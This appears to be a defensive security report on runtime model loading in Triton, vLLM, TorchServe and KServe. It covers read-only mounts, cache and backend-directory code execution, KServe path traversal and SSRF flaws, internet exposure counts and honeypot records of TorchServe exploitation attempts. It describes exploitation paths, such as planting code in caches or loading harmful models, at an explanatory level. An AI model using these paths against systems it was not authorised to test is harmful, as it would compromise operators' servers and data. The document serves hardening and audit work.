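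NVIDIA's security guide does not state where Triton puts these files. Triton probably writes them to a temporary directory, since the Python backend loads its script from a file. If so, the request might fail in a container with no writable directory. But operators shouldn't rely on this side effect, and Triton and its backends may need temporary space for other work. The dependable controls are NONE mode or a shared secret on the load API.

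### Writable directories outside the repository

A server loads more code than its models contain. NVIDIA warns about three Triton directories, where an untrusted file can lead to code execution.

| Directory | What Triton loads from it |
|---|---|
| `/opt/tritonserver/backends` | Libraries that run models |
| `/opt/tritonserver/repoagents` | Libraries for repository agents, which can process a model's files as Triton loads it |
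| `/opt/tritonserver/caches` | Libraries that implement caches |

All three are outside the model repository, so mounting `/models` read-only doesn't affect them. They are normally part of the container image, and a server that runs as an ordinary user probably can't write to them. The danger is greater if an operator has put custom backends on a shared volume. That volume needs its own read-only mount and its own limits on who can write to the storage.

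vLLM has a similar weakness in its caches. It compiles parts of a model into faster code and by default saves the result under `~/.cache/vllm`, so that the next start is quicker. According to vLLM, the server loads cached files without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run arbitrary code. Someone who can write to the cache may therefore be able to run code on the server without changing the model.

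Setting `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` turns off the compilation cache but does not remove every such directory. vLLM also uses the GPU programming language Triton, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server. When the compilation cache is off, the language stores its own cache in `~/.triton/cache`.

vLLM recommends file permissions that let only the owner of the vLLM process read and write the caches. This keeps out other accounts but not an attacker who controls vLLM itself. A cache directory that belongs to one pod and disappears with it limits that attacker, at the price of compiling again in each new pod. Sharing one cache among many servers avoids the delay, but a single compromised server could then plant code for all the others.

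Kubernetes can make the rest of a container's files read-only with the setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem`. The operator then mounts writable storage only where the server needs it, typically for temporary files and caches. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57852* describes a flaw in images for KServe ModelMesh, a component for serving many models. The build left `/etc/passwd`, which lists user accounts, writable by a group. An attacker who could already run commands in the container might edit the file to become root, the account with full rights there. A read-only root filesystem would have prevented that edit.

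Environment variables can also make a server load code from outside the repository. `PYTHONPATH` lists directories where Python looks for modules, so anyone who can set it may be able to make a server import a file from a writable directory. KServe now rejects this variable in its service and runtime definitions (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*).

### Why TorchServe writes to its own store

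When a model is registered from a web address, TorchServe copies it into its model store, so the server process needs write access to the store. This kind of registration should therefore fail if the store is read-only.

A read-only store would have blocked Kroll's earlier bypass of the URL allowlist, which depended on TorchServe leaving a copy of a forbidden archive in the store. A client could still register any archive already there, so a read-only store does not replace the registration switch.

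Pre-loading removes the need for a writable store. A separate program puts the approved archives in place before TorchServe starts, and the operator names them in the start command. TorchServe can then run with registration off and the store read-only, though it still needs a temporary directory to unpack the archives. KServe's built-in runtimes include TorchServe and Triton, and it can do the pre-loading for either.

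LoRA adapters can arrive the same way. KServe's *Multiple Storage URIs* describes fetching a base model and an adapter from separate addresses when the pod starts. vLLM's runtime LoRA switch can then stay off. Each source should have its own folder. If two sources share a folder, files with the same name may overwrite each other, and someone who controlled only the adapter's bucket could replace part of the base model.

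Some software does not work well with read-only storage. In *Cannot use Hugging Face cache on a read-only filesystem*, a user who wanted to avoid repeated downloads describes trouble using a cache on a disk that the training pods could only read. An operator who meets such an error might only need to add a small writable directory for temporary files, rather than make the whole volume writable.

Intel's *Model Caching* explains that when Intel's serving software can't find a model in its local cache, it passes the name to the inference engine, which looks for the model on Hugging Face. A mistyped path can therefore cause a server that was supposed to use approved files to try to download a model instead. If the engine has any writable directory for downloads, the attempt may succeed, and the operator may not notice. Blocking outgoing traffic to Hugging Face makes the download fail with a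 visible error.

### KServe's default and how to change it

KServe mounts models read-only for the model server by default, both when it downloads them and when they are on a PVC.

A pod description that MattiaSarti posted on GitHub in August 2025, in *KServe Custom Storage Initializer Problem with Models Registered on MinIO*, shows how this works for a download. The user was running KServe 0.15.0 with a model in S3-compatible storage. The storage initializer had write access to a temporary directory and saved the model there. The model server then mounted the same directory at `/mnt/models` with `readOnly: true`. The user's service definition did not include this setting, so KServe must have added it.

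KServe also gave the access keys to the storage initializer and left them out of the model server's environment, so an attacker who took over the server would not have found them there. However, the keys in this test were the storage administrator's, even though the initializer only needed read access. If a cloud provider instead attaches storage permissions to the pod's service account, the model server may have those permissions too.

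For a PVC, an operator can make the mount writable with an annotation on the service:

`storage.kserve.io/readonly: "false"`

KServe added this option in version 0.14, according to KServe's *Announcing* (2024). Anyone who may edit the service can add the annotation, so the default protects against a compromised server but not against a careless or malicious deployer. KServe documents the annotation for PVCs, but an auditor should search for it on every service and check the mount in the running pod to confirm whether the server can write.

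The read-only default covers only the model directory. The model server in MattiaSarti's pod ran without root or special system privileges, but its root filesystem was not read-only. KServe 0.18 applies Kubernetes's "restricted" security profile to its newer service type for language models. That profile also forbids root and limits privileges, but it does not require a read-only root filesystem, so the operator has to configure that separately.

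Models packaged as container images don't use this mount. In KServe's "modelcar" method, a second container in the pod holds the model, and `/mnt/models` is a link to that container's files. KServe's *pod* (2025), the code reference, describes the server reaching those files through the Linux process filesystem, so whether the server can write to them depends on ordinary file permissions. In KServe's example, only root can change the model file, so the file is protected unless the server runs as root. KServe's configuration also has a "native" mode that uses Kubernetes image volumes, which are read-only whatever account the server uses.

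### What else each case needs

| Case | What a read-only mount blocks | What it leaves open | Other setting needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls the server | Changes to files in the repository | The current attack, and uploads to the bucket if the server has a credential for it | Read-only storage credentials, or none in the server |
| Someone changes the storage behind a Triton server in POLL mode | Nothing | New code at the next check | NONE mode and tight limits on who can write to the storage |
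| A Triton load request contains the model files | Nothing | Code supplied by the caller | NONE mode, or a secret for the load API |
| Someone adds a library to Triton's backend, agent or cache directories | Nothing, unless the mount covers them | Code that Triton loads as part of itself | A read-only root filesystem, and separate read-only mounts for custom backends |
| Someone changes vLLM's caches | Nothing | Code in cached files | A private cache for each pod |
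| A client registers a TorchServe model by web address | Saving the archive in the store | Registration of archives already there | `enable_model_api` left off |
| A deployer adds KServe's write annotation | Nothing, because the mount is now writable | Lasting changes to the PVC by a compromised server | Limits on who can edit the service |

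## What does KServe check before it fetches a model?

KServe checks little more than whether it supports the type of address. Anyone allowed to create the Kubernetes resource that describes a model service can point it at any public bucket or website, so permission to create that resource is the main control. KServe has a second downloader, which adds models to running servers. In 2025 auditors found that this downloader could write files outside the model's directory. Version 0.17.0 fixed related errors, but KServe's release notes don't mention a fix for this flaw.

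### From an address to a running server

Kubernetes users send the cluster a structured document, called a resource, that describes what they want to run. KServe adds its own types of resource. The main one, InferenceService, describes a model and the server that will run it. Its `storageUri` field gives the model's address.

1. A deployer sends an InferenceService to the cluster. Kubernetes checks whether the deployer may create this type of resource in the chosen namespace, a section of the cluster with its own permissions.
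2. KServe sets up a pod for the model server and adds the storage initializer to it as an init container. Kubernetes runs an init container to completion before it starts the pod's main containers.
3. KServe gives the initializer two values: the address from `storageUri` and a destination, such as `/mnt/models`.
4. The initializer downloads the files, using any credentials that KServe has given it.
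5. The model server starts and loads the files from a read-only mount.

The model server never handles the address. A client who could reach TorchServe's management port could make the server download a file, but a client who can reach only a KServe model server's port can't start the initializer or change the address it downloads from. KServe doesn't remove the server's own loading features, though. Inside a KServe pod, a Triton server in EXPLICIT mode can still load models through its API, and a vLLM server with the runtime LoRA switch on can still load adapters.

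According to KServe's documentation, the initializer logs in to different storage providers, downloads from them and supports custom certificates. The documentation doesn't mention comparing files with an approved hash or checking a signature. The server therefore gets whatever files are at the address when the pod starts.

### Who can create an InferenceService

Anyone who can create an InferenceService can usually run code in the cluster, either by choosing a model that contains code or by specifying their own container image instead of one of KServe's built-in servers. Permission to edit an existing InferenceService is just as powerful, because changing its `storageUri` puts a different model behind a name that applications already use.

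More accounts can have this permission than an operator expects. Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes that operators often install with KServe, gives each user or team a profile with its own namespace. According to the security blog Insinuator (2026), notebooks and pipelines in each profile run under a service account (an identity for programs) called `default-editor`, which can create and manage resources in the cluster. If this account can create InferenceServices, any code in a notebook can deploy a model. An operator can check by running `kubectl auth can-i create inferenceservices` as that account.

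Attackers may also be able to bypass Kubeflow's own login checks. Korczynski and Korczynski (2025), in *Kubeflow Security Audit*, found that the backend for notebooks checks that a request has a header containing a user name, but not that the sender is that user. An attacker inside the cluster who can reach the backend directly might be able to start a notebook in someone else's profile and get that profile's `default-editor` account. The auditors found this late and ran out of time to assess it. They rated it critical mainly so that Kubeflow's developers would follow it up, and said the rating could change a lot.

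### What the credentials limit

The initializer needs credentials to read a private bucket. In an example from HPE's *Using KServe to Deploy a Model on S3 Object Storage*, the user stores an access key in a Secret, the Kubernetes resource for sensitive values, and attaches the Secret to a service account. The user then specifies that account in the InferenceService.

This protects private models from outsiders, but it does little to stop the server from loading outside models. A stranger's public bucket needs no credentials, and the Secret in HPE's example has a setting for anonymous access. Private models aren't fully protected from colleagues either, because Kubernetes lets anyone who can create pods in a namespace run them under any service account there. A deployer who can't read a Secret may therefore still be able to use it by naming the service account it belongs to.

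In HPE's example, the Secret also contains the address of a storage service inside the cluster. The initializer would then presumably look for every `s3://` address on that service, so it couldn't fetch models from Amazon buckets. A deployer can get around this by using a different service account or an ordinary web address.

The same example turns off both HTTPS and certificate checks. Someone who could intercept traffic between the pod and the storage service could replace the model in transit, and KServe has no documented check that would detect the change. An operator who copies the example should turn both back on.

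KServe has also had a flaw in how it protects credentials. Aikido's *github.com/kserve/kserve is vulnerable to Insufficiently Protected Credentials* (2025) lists versions 0.14.0 to 0.15.2 as affected and 0.16.0 as the fix. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity but doesn't give its cause, so it is unclear whether the storage keys were at risk.

### Does `ClusterStorageContainer` restrict sources?

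KServe chooses a downloader using a list of address types in a resource called `ClusterStorageContainer`. KServe added this resource in version 0.11 to let users supply their own downloaders, not as an allowlist.

Each `ClusterStorageContainer` has a list of address formats, which KServe's *Storage Containers* describes as either prefixes or regular expressions. The default list covers Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, the Hadoop file system and Microsoft's Azure storage. The last entry is `https?://(.+)/(.+)`, which matches any web address with something after the host name. The default list is therefore almost as open as TorchServe's default allowlist, although it has no entry for `file://`.

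Adding a new `ClusterStorageContainer` with a longer prefix, such as `s3://company-models/`, would not turn the list into an allowlist, because the default one would still accept every other bucket. Addresses in the company's bucket would also match both resources, and KServe warns that there is no guarantee which one it will use.

The operator would have to edit the default resource, but removing a format from the list may not block it. KServe does not document what happens to an address that matches no entry. The published list has no entry for Hugging Face, PVCs or container images, yet KServe supports all three, and its code reference shows separate prefixes for PVCs and container images. The operator should test the edit by trying to deploy a harmless model from an address that ought to fail, and repeat the test after each upgrade, because KServe's Helm chart (its installation package)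 includes the default resource and might restore the original list.

The resource applies to the whole cluster, according to KServe, so only cluster administrators should be able to edit it. Anyone else who could edit it could replace the downloader with their own program, which would then handle other teams' models and storage credentials. The published default also refers to the downloader's image by the tag `latest` rather than a fixed digest.

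A custom downloader can provide a real check. In KServe's example, a deployer gives the address `model-registry://iris/v1`, and the downloader looks up that model in Kubeflow's Model Registry. The registry returns the Google Cloud Storage location that someone entered when registering the model. A company could let only reviewers register models, and deployers would then choose from approved names. But this works only if KServe rejects all other types of address, which requires an admission policy or a similar rule. The reviewers would also be approving a location rather than the files stored there.

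For version 0.17.0, KServe lists initializer support for downloading from Git repositories and an option to download only selected files. An operator might be able to use the file selection option to leave out Python scripts and pickled weights when a repository also has safetensors files, though a deployer who controls the setting could presumably undo this.

### The agent downloads models for running servers

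The KServe agent is a program that runs in its own container beside the model server. It can download models for multi-model serving, in which one server holds many models and users add more while it runs. A user describes each extra model in a resource called TrainedModel, which has its own address field. The agent fetches the files and sends the server a request to load them.

| | Storage initializer | Agent |
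|---|---|---|
| When it downloads | Before the model server starts | While the server is running |
| Resource with the address | InferenceService | TrainedModel |
| Programming language | Python | Go |
| Sources | S3, Google Cloud Storage, Azure, web addresses, Hadoop, Hugging Face and others | S3, Google Cloud Storage and web addresses |

The agent therefore brings back runtime loading, which the initializer avoids. An operator who restricts who can create InferenceServices has to restrict TrainedModels too.

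The agent also has its own list of supported sources. pkg.go.dev's *storage* (2024), the reference page for the agent's download code, shows a fixed list of four protocols: S3, Google Cloud Storage, HTTPS and HTTP. Changes to a `ClusterStorageContainer` probably don't affect this list. The code also limits decompressed data to 1 GB by default, which helps protect against small archives that expand to fill a disk.

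Many security records don't distinguish between the two programs, but an operator needs to know which one a flaw affects. A cluster that serves one model per InferenceService and has no TrainedModels probably never runs the agent's download code, even if it runs the agent for another purpose, such as logging requests.

### What the 2025 audit found

In August and September 2025, two researchers at the security company Ada Logics audited six Kubeflow code repositories. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arranged the work, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for it. The auditors modelled likely threats, read the source code, and set up fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to find crashes. They reported 14 security issues.

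KServe was not among the six repositories in the audit's scope, but two of the 14 issues were in its code. Korczynski and Korczynski produced threat models and added fuzzing for projects in scope, but not for KServe. The audit is therefore good evidence of these two flaws, but only weak evidence that KServe had no others.

The auditors scored each issue from 1 to 5 for exposure and from 1 to 5 for potential harm, then added the two scores. They rated both KServe issues as moderate, which means a total of 6 or 7. The report's links for both issues lead to the agent's directory, `pkg/agent/storage`, so neither finding is about the storage initializer.

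One issue is a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the agent's HTTPS downloader, which sends a request to the address in the resource without checking where it leads. The auditors described the flaw in one sentence and a code excerpt, and referred to a similar flaw in Kubeflow Pipelines for the explanation. For that flaw, they recommended a list of trusted domains and a block on private network addresses. They also advised checking the address again after each redirect, because a permitted website could otherwise forward the request to an internal service.

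The other issue is a path traversal in the downloader for Google Cloud Storage. The agent builds each local file path by joining the model's directory to the name of the stored object. Google allows almost any characters in these names, including "..", so a name can point outside the model's directory. If a file already exists at the resulting path, the agent replaces it with the downloaded one. The auditors looked only briefly at the S3 downloader, but said it had the same problem.

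They demonstrated the flaw in a test with simulated storage, where an object with ".." in its name replaced a stand-in password file one level above the model's directory. The report describes the target as a mock `/etc/passwd`, but the mock `etc` directory held a separate file, which the test confirmed had not changed. The finding still holds, because a name with more ".." steps would reach other directories.

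An attacker needs write access to the bucket but no access to the cluster. With that access they could already replace the model, so the flaw helps them most when the model can't carry code, for example because the server accepts only safetensors weights. The flaw is also more serious on a server with many models, because the agent keeps each model in its own folder under a shared directory. Someone who controls one team's bucket could probably overwrite another team's model. The agent can change only files that its container can write to, so the likely effect is narrower than the auditors' description of arbitrary files on the victim's machine.

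### Which flaws version 0.17.0 fixed

KServe 0.17.0 fixed two other path traversals. According to Aikido's *kserve is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026), they affected all versions up to 0.16.0. In one, the HTTPS downloader used part of the web address to build a file path and deleted any file already there, so a crafted address could delete files elsewhere. In the other, the `extractTarFiles` function unpacked archives without checking where each file would land. TorchServe had the same error in how it unpacked model archives.

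The HTTPS code belongs to the agent, though Aikido wrongly attributes it to the storage initializer. Both the audit's links and a later proposed change place the file, `https.go`, in the agent's directory. The archive function is almost certainly part of the agent too, because its name follows the usual style of Go rather than Python, and the agent's package has a limit for decompressed data.

The mistake matters because Aikido lists the affected software as KServe's Python package and advises users to upgrade it. That upgrade alone would not replace the agent, which is a Go program in its own container image. An operator has to update the KServe installation and check that running pods use the new agent image.

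| Flaw | Component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SSRF through web addresses | Agent | No fix named in the release notes |
| Object names that lead outside the model's directory | Agent (Google Cloud Storage, and probably S3) | No fix named in the release notes |
| Web addresses that cause files to be deleted | Agent | Fixed in 0.17.0 |
| Archive entries that lead outside the target directory | Almost certainly the agent | Fixed in 0.17.0 |

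KServe's release notes for changes between 0.16.0 and the first test version of 0.18.0 list both fixes but don't mention object names. The fix to `https.go` would not have covered object names, because the Google Cloud Storage downloader creates its files through a different function. The developers may have fixed the problem in 0.16.0, or under a general title such as "Address several CVEs". An operator who uses multi-model serving can check whether their version has the problem by running the auditors' published test against its source code.

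The HTTPS fix may also have been incomplete. In *fix*, Spolti (2026) proposed a stricter check for Open Data Hub, a Red Hat-backed AI platform that keeps its own copy of KServe. The existing check refused paths containing ".." and paths in a list of protected system directories, but it accepted the root directory and rejected harmless file names with two full stops in a row. Spolti's version refuses the root directory and looks for ".." only at the start of a path.

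Spolti reasons that the code first simplifies the path, after which ".." can remain only at the start of a relative path. But a full path, which begins at the top of the file system, therefore contains no ".." by the time the code checks it. If the downloader uses full paths, the only remaining check is the list of protected directories, and another model's folder is unlikely to be on it. A reviewer suggested adding three more system directories to the list. Requiring the final path to be inside the model's own directory would be safer than listing places to avoid.

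### Is the SSRF a flaw or intended behaviour?

KServe's developers don't appear to have fixed the SSRF or publicly called it intended behaviour. The audit lists its status only as "Reported", and the release notes don't mention a fix.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the SSRF unfixed. The field is meant to fetch a model from an address the user supplies, and TorchServe's maintainers defended their open allowlist in much the same way. Anyone who can create an InferenceService can also run their own container and send requests to internal services from there, so the SSRF gives them almost no additional access.

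The argument is weaker when the person who supplies the address has fewer rights. A company might let staff create TrainedModels but not pods, or offer a web form that puts the address a user enters into a resource. In both cases the agent could reach parts of the network that the user can't. The storage initializer probably carries the same risk, because its default list also accepts any web address, although the auditors didn't report it there. Operators with either setup should check addresses before they reach KServe and limit the pods' outgoing traffic.

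### Reports about the initializer

The initializer has fewer security reports than the agent. A July 2024 report on huntr describes arbitrary file overwriting in `Storage.download`, a function in KServe's Python code. The initializer uses that code to fetch models, so the report probably applies to it. Huntr marked the report "informative", a label for reports that it doesn't treat as confirmed vulnerabilities.

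Sonatype (2025), a company that tracks flaws in open-source software, lists another KServe path traversal with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. This is probably a separate flaw, because the newest affected version of the Go code listed is 0.14.1 and the entry links to an earlier code change than the two in 0.17.0. The entry doesn't include the cause or the affected component, so an operator running 0.14.1 or older has good reason to upgrade whether or not they use the agent.

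## How often are these controls off, undone or attacked in practice?

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often operators turn these controls off. Several official templates and guides turn runtime loading on. Internet scans give rough counts of the TorchServe and vLLM servers that strangers could reach, but none checked the settings that restrict loading. Decoy servers have recorded attempts to exploit TorchServe's open allowlist since November 2025. There appears to be no public report of an attacker loading a harmful model or adapter into an organisation's TorchServe, Triton, vLLM or KServe server.

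### Templates that turn runtime loading on

Triton starts in NONE mode by default, but NVIDIA's quick-start command in the Triton README selects EXPLICIT mode, which lets clients load models through the API. The command names one sample model, and nothing in the example loads another. NVIDIA gives no reason for the choice, but the sample repository may hold several models, and EXPLICIT mode lets the command load only the one it needs.

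The same command uses Docker's host networking, which skips the step where an operator chooses which of the container's ports other machines can reach. It also sets no shared secret for the load API and leaves the repository writable.

This matters little on a developer's own machine behind a firewall, where most people run a quick-start, but it does matter if someone later copies the command to a cloud machine with a public address and changes only the model's name. The README links to NVIDIA's security guide, but well below the command, as the last item in a list of installation and deployment guides.

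DeepStream, NVIDIA's software for analysing video, has an extension that also defaults to EXPLICIT mode, according to NVIDIA's *NvTritonExt*. This probably doesn't give strangers a load endpoint, because the extension runs Triton inside the application through a C programming interface and none of its listed settings opens Triton's HTTP or gRPC ports. The application decides what to load, so the danger would come from an application that takes a model's name from its users.

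For vLLM, at least two published guides turn on the runtime LoRA switch, which lets clients add adapters to a running server. The AIBrix template does so on an address that only programs inside the cluster can reach, but other details of it are less careful:

- It uses vLLM 0.7.1. That version is older than the fix for the API-key bypass and the fix for the first bypass of the remote-code flag, so an operator who copies the template unchanged has known flaws in two other controls.
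- It opens a port on a helper container in the same pod. AIBrix's controller registers adapters through this helper by default, so a network rule that protects only vLLM's port may leave another way to load one.
- AIBrix also offers a version with an API key, but in its example the operator writes the key as plain text in the resource that describes the adapter. Anyone who may read those resources can read the key.

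AIBrix's production advice covers extra copies of the server, health checks and monitoring, but not who should be able to reach the load endpoint.

Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models, has a *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* that shows how to set the switch, start vLLM with room for four adapters, and then send a load request from the same machine. The guide has no security warning, and its commands don't set an API key. Trying out a newly trained adapter is the kind of local development vLLM's developers intended the switch for. But a reader who starts from Unsloth's page won't see the warning that vLLM's own guide puts beside the instructions.

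LeakIX, an organisation that scans the internet for exposed services, argues in *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) that such examples spread because people copy them as written. It says people do this because "that's how you follow a tutorial", not because they are lazy. This is a plausible opinion from people who see many exposed servers, but LeakIX gives no measured rate of copying.

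The examples above can't provide a rate either, because they were chosen for turning loading on. A fair estimate would require sampling public deployment files that start vLLM with adapters and counting how many set the switch. There appears to be no such study for any of the four programs.

### Platforms that add their own protection

In Amazon SageMaker's multi-model mode for Triton, a prediction request can load a model. This mode is off by default, according to AWS's *Model deployment with Triton Inference Server*. Unless an operator turns it on, the server loads a single model that the operator named during setup.

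The caller also has to go through an AWS API call rather than connect directly to Triton's port, and needs AWS credentials with permission to make that call. SageMaker doesn't support gRPC, a route that operators elsewhere can forget to restrict.

Triton's shared-secret protection probably doesn't work on SageMaker, because clients normally send the secret in a custom HTTP header, and AWS states that SageMaker doesn't allow custom headers. An operator who wants some callers to load models and others only to use them would have to rely on AWS permissions. An auditor should also check the variable `SAGEMAKER_TRITON_ADDITIONAL_ARGS`, which can add any option to Triton's start command.

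TorchServe's history shows that exposure depends heavily on whether the cloud provider or the customer runs the server. Katz and colleagues found that container images from Amazon and Google exposed TorchServe's management API by default. Amazon's affected images included versions for CPUs, GPUs and two of its own chip designs. The researchers also listed seven open-source projects that had inherited the problem, including KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow, but did not publish a test of each one.

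Customers who ran these images themselves got the unsafe setting. Oligo Security wrote that Amazon's and Google's fully managed services had extra controls that reduced the exposure. Oligo did not describe these controls, so it is hard to judge how much they helped.

Amazon corrected its images on 12 September 2023, twenty days before Meta corrected the default in TorchServe itself. A company that publishes an image can therefore protect its users without waiting for the original developers. But an unsafe setting in a popular image also reaches everyone who uses it.

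### How many TorchServe servers could outsiders reach?

Oligo's researchers gave two figures in the company's original announcement, "thousands" and "tens of thousands". The difference comes at least partly from the method.

The researchers noticed that TorchServe's management API gives a distinctive reply to an empty request. They searched for that exact reply in Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found thousands of servers. They also used what they call a simple IP scanner, which found tens of thousands of addresses.

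Neither account gives an exact count, the scan date or the range of addresses scanned. SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies* repeats the larger figure but says only that the servers "could be vulnerable".

"Thousands" is the better-supported figure because the researchers published the search term, and anyone with Censys access could have repeated the search at the time. The scanner may have found servers that Censys missed, or it may have counted other software on the same port. There is no way to tell without a description of how the scanner recognised TorchServe.

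Even the Censys search shows only that a server was reachable, not its version or allowlist. In 2023 most reachable servers were probably exploitable, because the defaults let almost anyone who could reach the management port register a model. The count is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the number of exploitable servers that Censys found.

The same search would be much less informative now. TorchServe has refused registration by default since version 0.11.1, but a server that refuses it may well still give the same reply.

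Oligo Security also wrote that it was "able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world". It didn't say in either of its accounts how many servers its researchers ran code on, or whether the owners had agreed. The company released a free tool that tests whether a given server has the allowlist flaw, so it had a way to tell vulnerable servers from those that were only reachable. It doesn't appear to have published results from running the tool on the servers it found.

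There is also no total to compare the count with. SecurityWeek reported more than 30,000 downloads of TorchServe a month and over a million downloads of its container image. These figures don't give the number of servers, because an automated testing system may download the same package hundreds of times, and one downloaded image may run on hundreds of machines.

### What a 2025 scan found for vLLM

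The best published figures for vLLM come from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025). They used FOFA, a search engine similar to Censys, to look for 15 kinds of software for running language models. As of 20 April 2025, they had found 320,102 services, including 6,077 running vLLM. Almost half of the services, 155,423, were running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine.

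The researchers then sampled each kind of service and sent requests without logging in. Of the 362 vLLM services sampled, 10 (2.76%) returned a successful response. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 1.5% and 5%, or roughly 90 to 300 of the 6,077 services.

That is far below Ollama's rate, where 309 of 384 services answered. But several details make the vLLM figure less reliable than it looks.

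Hou and colleagues found vLLM servers by searching for web pages on port 8000 with "vLLM" in the title. A server that only answers API requests doesn't need a web page with a title, so the search could have missed ordinary vLLM servers. It could also have picked up other pages with "vLLM" in the title. They checked some of their results by hand but don't report an error rate for vLLM.

Some of the responses also look wrong for vLLM. The study records a successful response from a fine-tuning endpoint, although vLLM doesn't train models. Some of the ten services may have been other software, or a proxy that answers every request the same way.

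The number of services may also be much larger than the number of machines. The researchers found 6,206 services under a single domain name on just two IP addresses. They take this as a sign of automated hosting from templates and name vLLM as one of the programs common in such groups. Some of the services could instead be decoys. Either way, counting each one as a separate deployment would exaggerate the exposure.

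The most relevant part of the study for runtime loading is a category of endpoints that load, list, delete or inspect models. The researchers tried two of these on the vLLM services, and neither returned a successful response. They don't name the two in their results, so it is unclear whether they tested the adapter-loading endpoint. The study can't show how many vLLM servers had LoRA enabled.

It does give such figures for Ollama, which requires no login by default. The endpoint that downloads a new model into a running server responded in 256 of 384 cases, or two thirds. A response doesn't prove that a download would have succeeded, but this appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring exposed runtime loading across the internet.

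*Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a year-long study of exposed Ollama servers, rightly warns against applying that rate to vLLM, because other programs differ from Ollama in which addresses they listen on, how they authenticate users and how people install them. The study also criticises single-day scans, which can't distinguish a server exposed for an hour from one that stays open for months. That criticism applies to the vLLM figure and to both of Oligo's.

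There appear to be no published counts for Triton or KServe, and none for TorchServe since Oligo's. Censys planned an AI section in its 2026 report on the state of the internet, but the preview names Ollama and several tools for building AI applications, and none of the four programs here. KServe is especially hard to count from outside because it deploys other model servers. A scanner that reaches a KServe deployment may detect only TorchServe, Triton or vLLM, or the gateway in front of them.

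### Ready-made attack tools and predictions

An attack needs less skill once someone has published a working tool. Rapid7 maintains Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing whether attacks work, and added a module for ShellTorch soon after the 2023 disclosure. The module relies on the YAML flaw, so it works only on TorchServe versions before 0.8.2. Upgrading does not close an open allowlist, however. A public template for Nuclei, a scanning tool, also lets anyone quickly check many servers for the flaw.

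These tools show that an attack is easy, but they don't show that anyone has carried one out. Neither does a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

*Critical TorchServe Vulnerability (CVE-2023-43654) Enables Remote Code Execution*, an article by the security company SonicWall, quotes a forecast score of 92.37% for TorchServe's allowlist flaw and concludes that exploitation is "highly probable". That is a fair reading of the forecast, but the article reports no observed attack, and its demonstration shows the company's own test.

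By 20 October 2026 the score had fallen to 42.5%. A new version of the scoring system, released on 15 June 2026, changed how it turns its calculations into probabilities, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, a company that helped create the system. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable, and the drop doesn't mean that attackers had lost interest. The ranking is steadier, and even with the lower score, the TorchServe flaw still ranked above more than 98% of all scored flaws.

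vLLM's flaws have far lower scores. Wiz gave about 0.045% for the first bypass of the remote-code flag, and reported no public exploit and no known attacks. SonicWall's figure for TorchServe is about 2,000 times as high, and both appear to come from before the change in June.

This difference is partly real, because the vLLM flaw is harder to reach from outside, but it may also partly reflect what researchers can see. A decoy server records attacks that arrive over the network, but not those where a company downloads a harmful model from a public site and the code runs at start-up. A system trained on recorded attacks would probably give a flaw exploited this way a low score even if attackers were using it.

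### Recorded attempts against TorchServe

The strongest evidence of real attacks on any of these controls comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. According to GCVE (2023), the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks, first recorded attempts to exploit the TorchServe allowlist flaw on 26 November 2025. The most recent entry is for 20 October 2026, when its honeypots received 48 connections.

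The traffic seems to be light. The record also lists 3 for that day and averages of 1 or 2 a day over the previous week, month and quarter, but it doesn't define these figures. They probably count attacking addresses, in which case three machines made all 48 connections.

GCVE marks the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence, but describes the evidence as exploitation attempts. A honeypot has no real model or customer data, so these records don't show that anyone has broken into a working server. They also don't show what the attackers wanted, and some may have been checking for the flaw for a scanning company.

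VulnCheck, a security company, added this flaw to its own list of exploited flaws on the same day Shadowserver first recorded an attempt. The matching date suggests that VulnCheck relied on Shadowserver's data, so the two listings probably count as one piece of evidence.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has not put the flaw on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. In September 2024 it recorded only that the attack had been demonstrated publicly and could be automated. That assessment came more than a year before the first honeypot record, so the two don't contradict each other.

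Almost 26 months passed between the publication of the TorchServe flaw and the first recorded attempt to exploit it. Attackers may have tried earlier without being recorded, because the Metasploit module had been available since 2023 and Shadowserver may only have started looking for this attack in November 2025.

For Triton and vLLM there appears to be no comparable record of attempts to load a model or adapter.

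### Decoys that imitate vLLM and its neighbours

For *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a honeypot that imitated 14 AI services, including a vLLM server, on one machine for eight weeks from May to July 2026. They recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. About two thirds of the requests were only for a list of models or the front page, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

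The researchers recovered harmful code only from requests to a decoy for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to different language models. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing it. A separate search of all the stored requests found no harmful code sent to the vLLM decoy.

This is weak evidence that attackers leave vLLM alone. The decoy ran on port 8001, while vLLM's guides and templates use 8000, so it may have missed scanners that try only the usual port. The researchers also designed it to catch harmful data in requests for text, and they don't describe imitating the adapter-loading endpoint. Most importantly, a request to load an adapter contains only a name and a location, so a search for code would miss it.

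The attack on the LiteLLM decoy is still relevant to model servers. The attackers used a documented feature for testing connections, which starts whatever program the caller specifies. TorchServe's registration call also runs code that the caller supplies, by design. The attackers' program would have searched the machine for cloud credentials and other secrets. Within three days a longer version appeared that covered more cloud services, so someone was still developing it.

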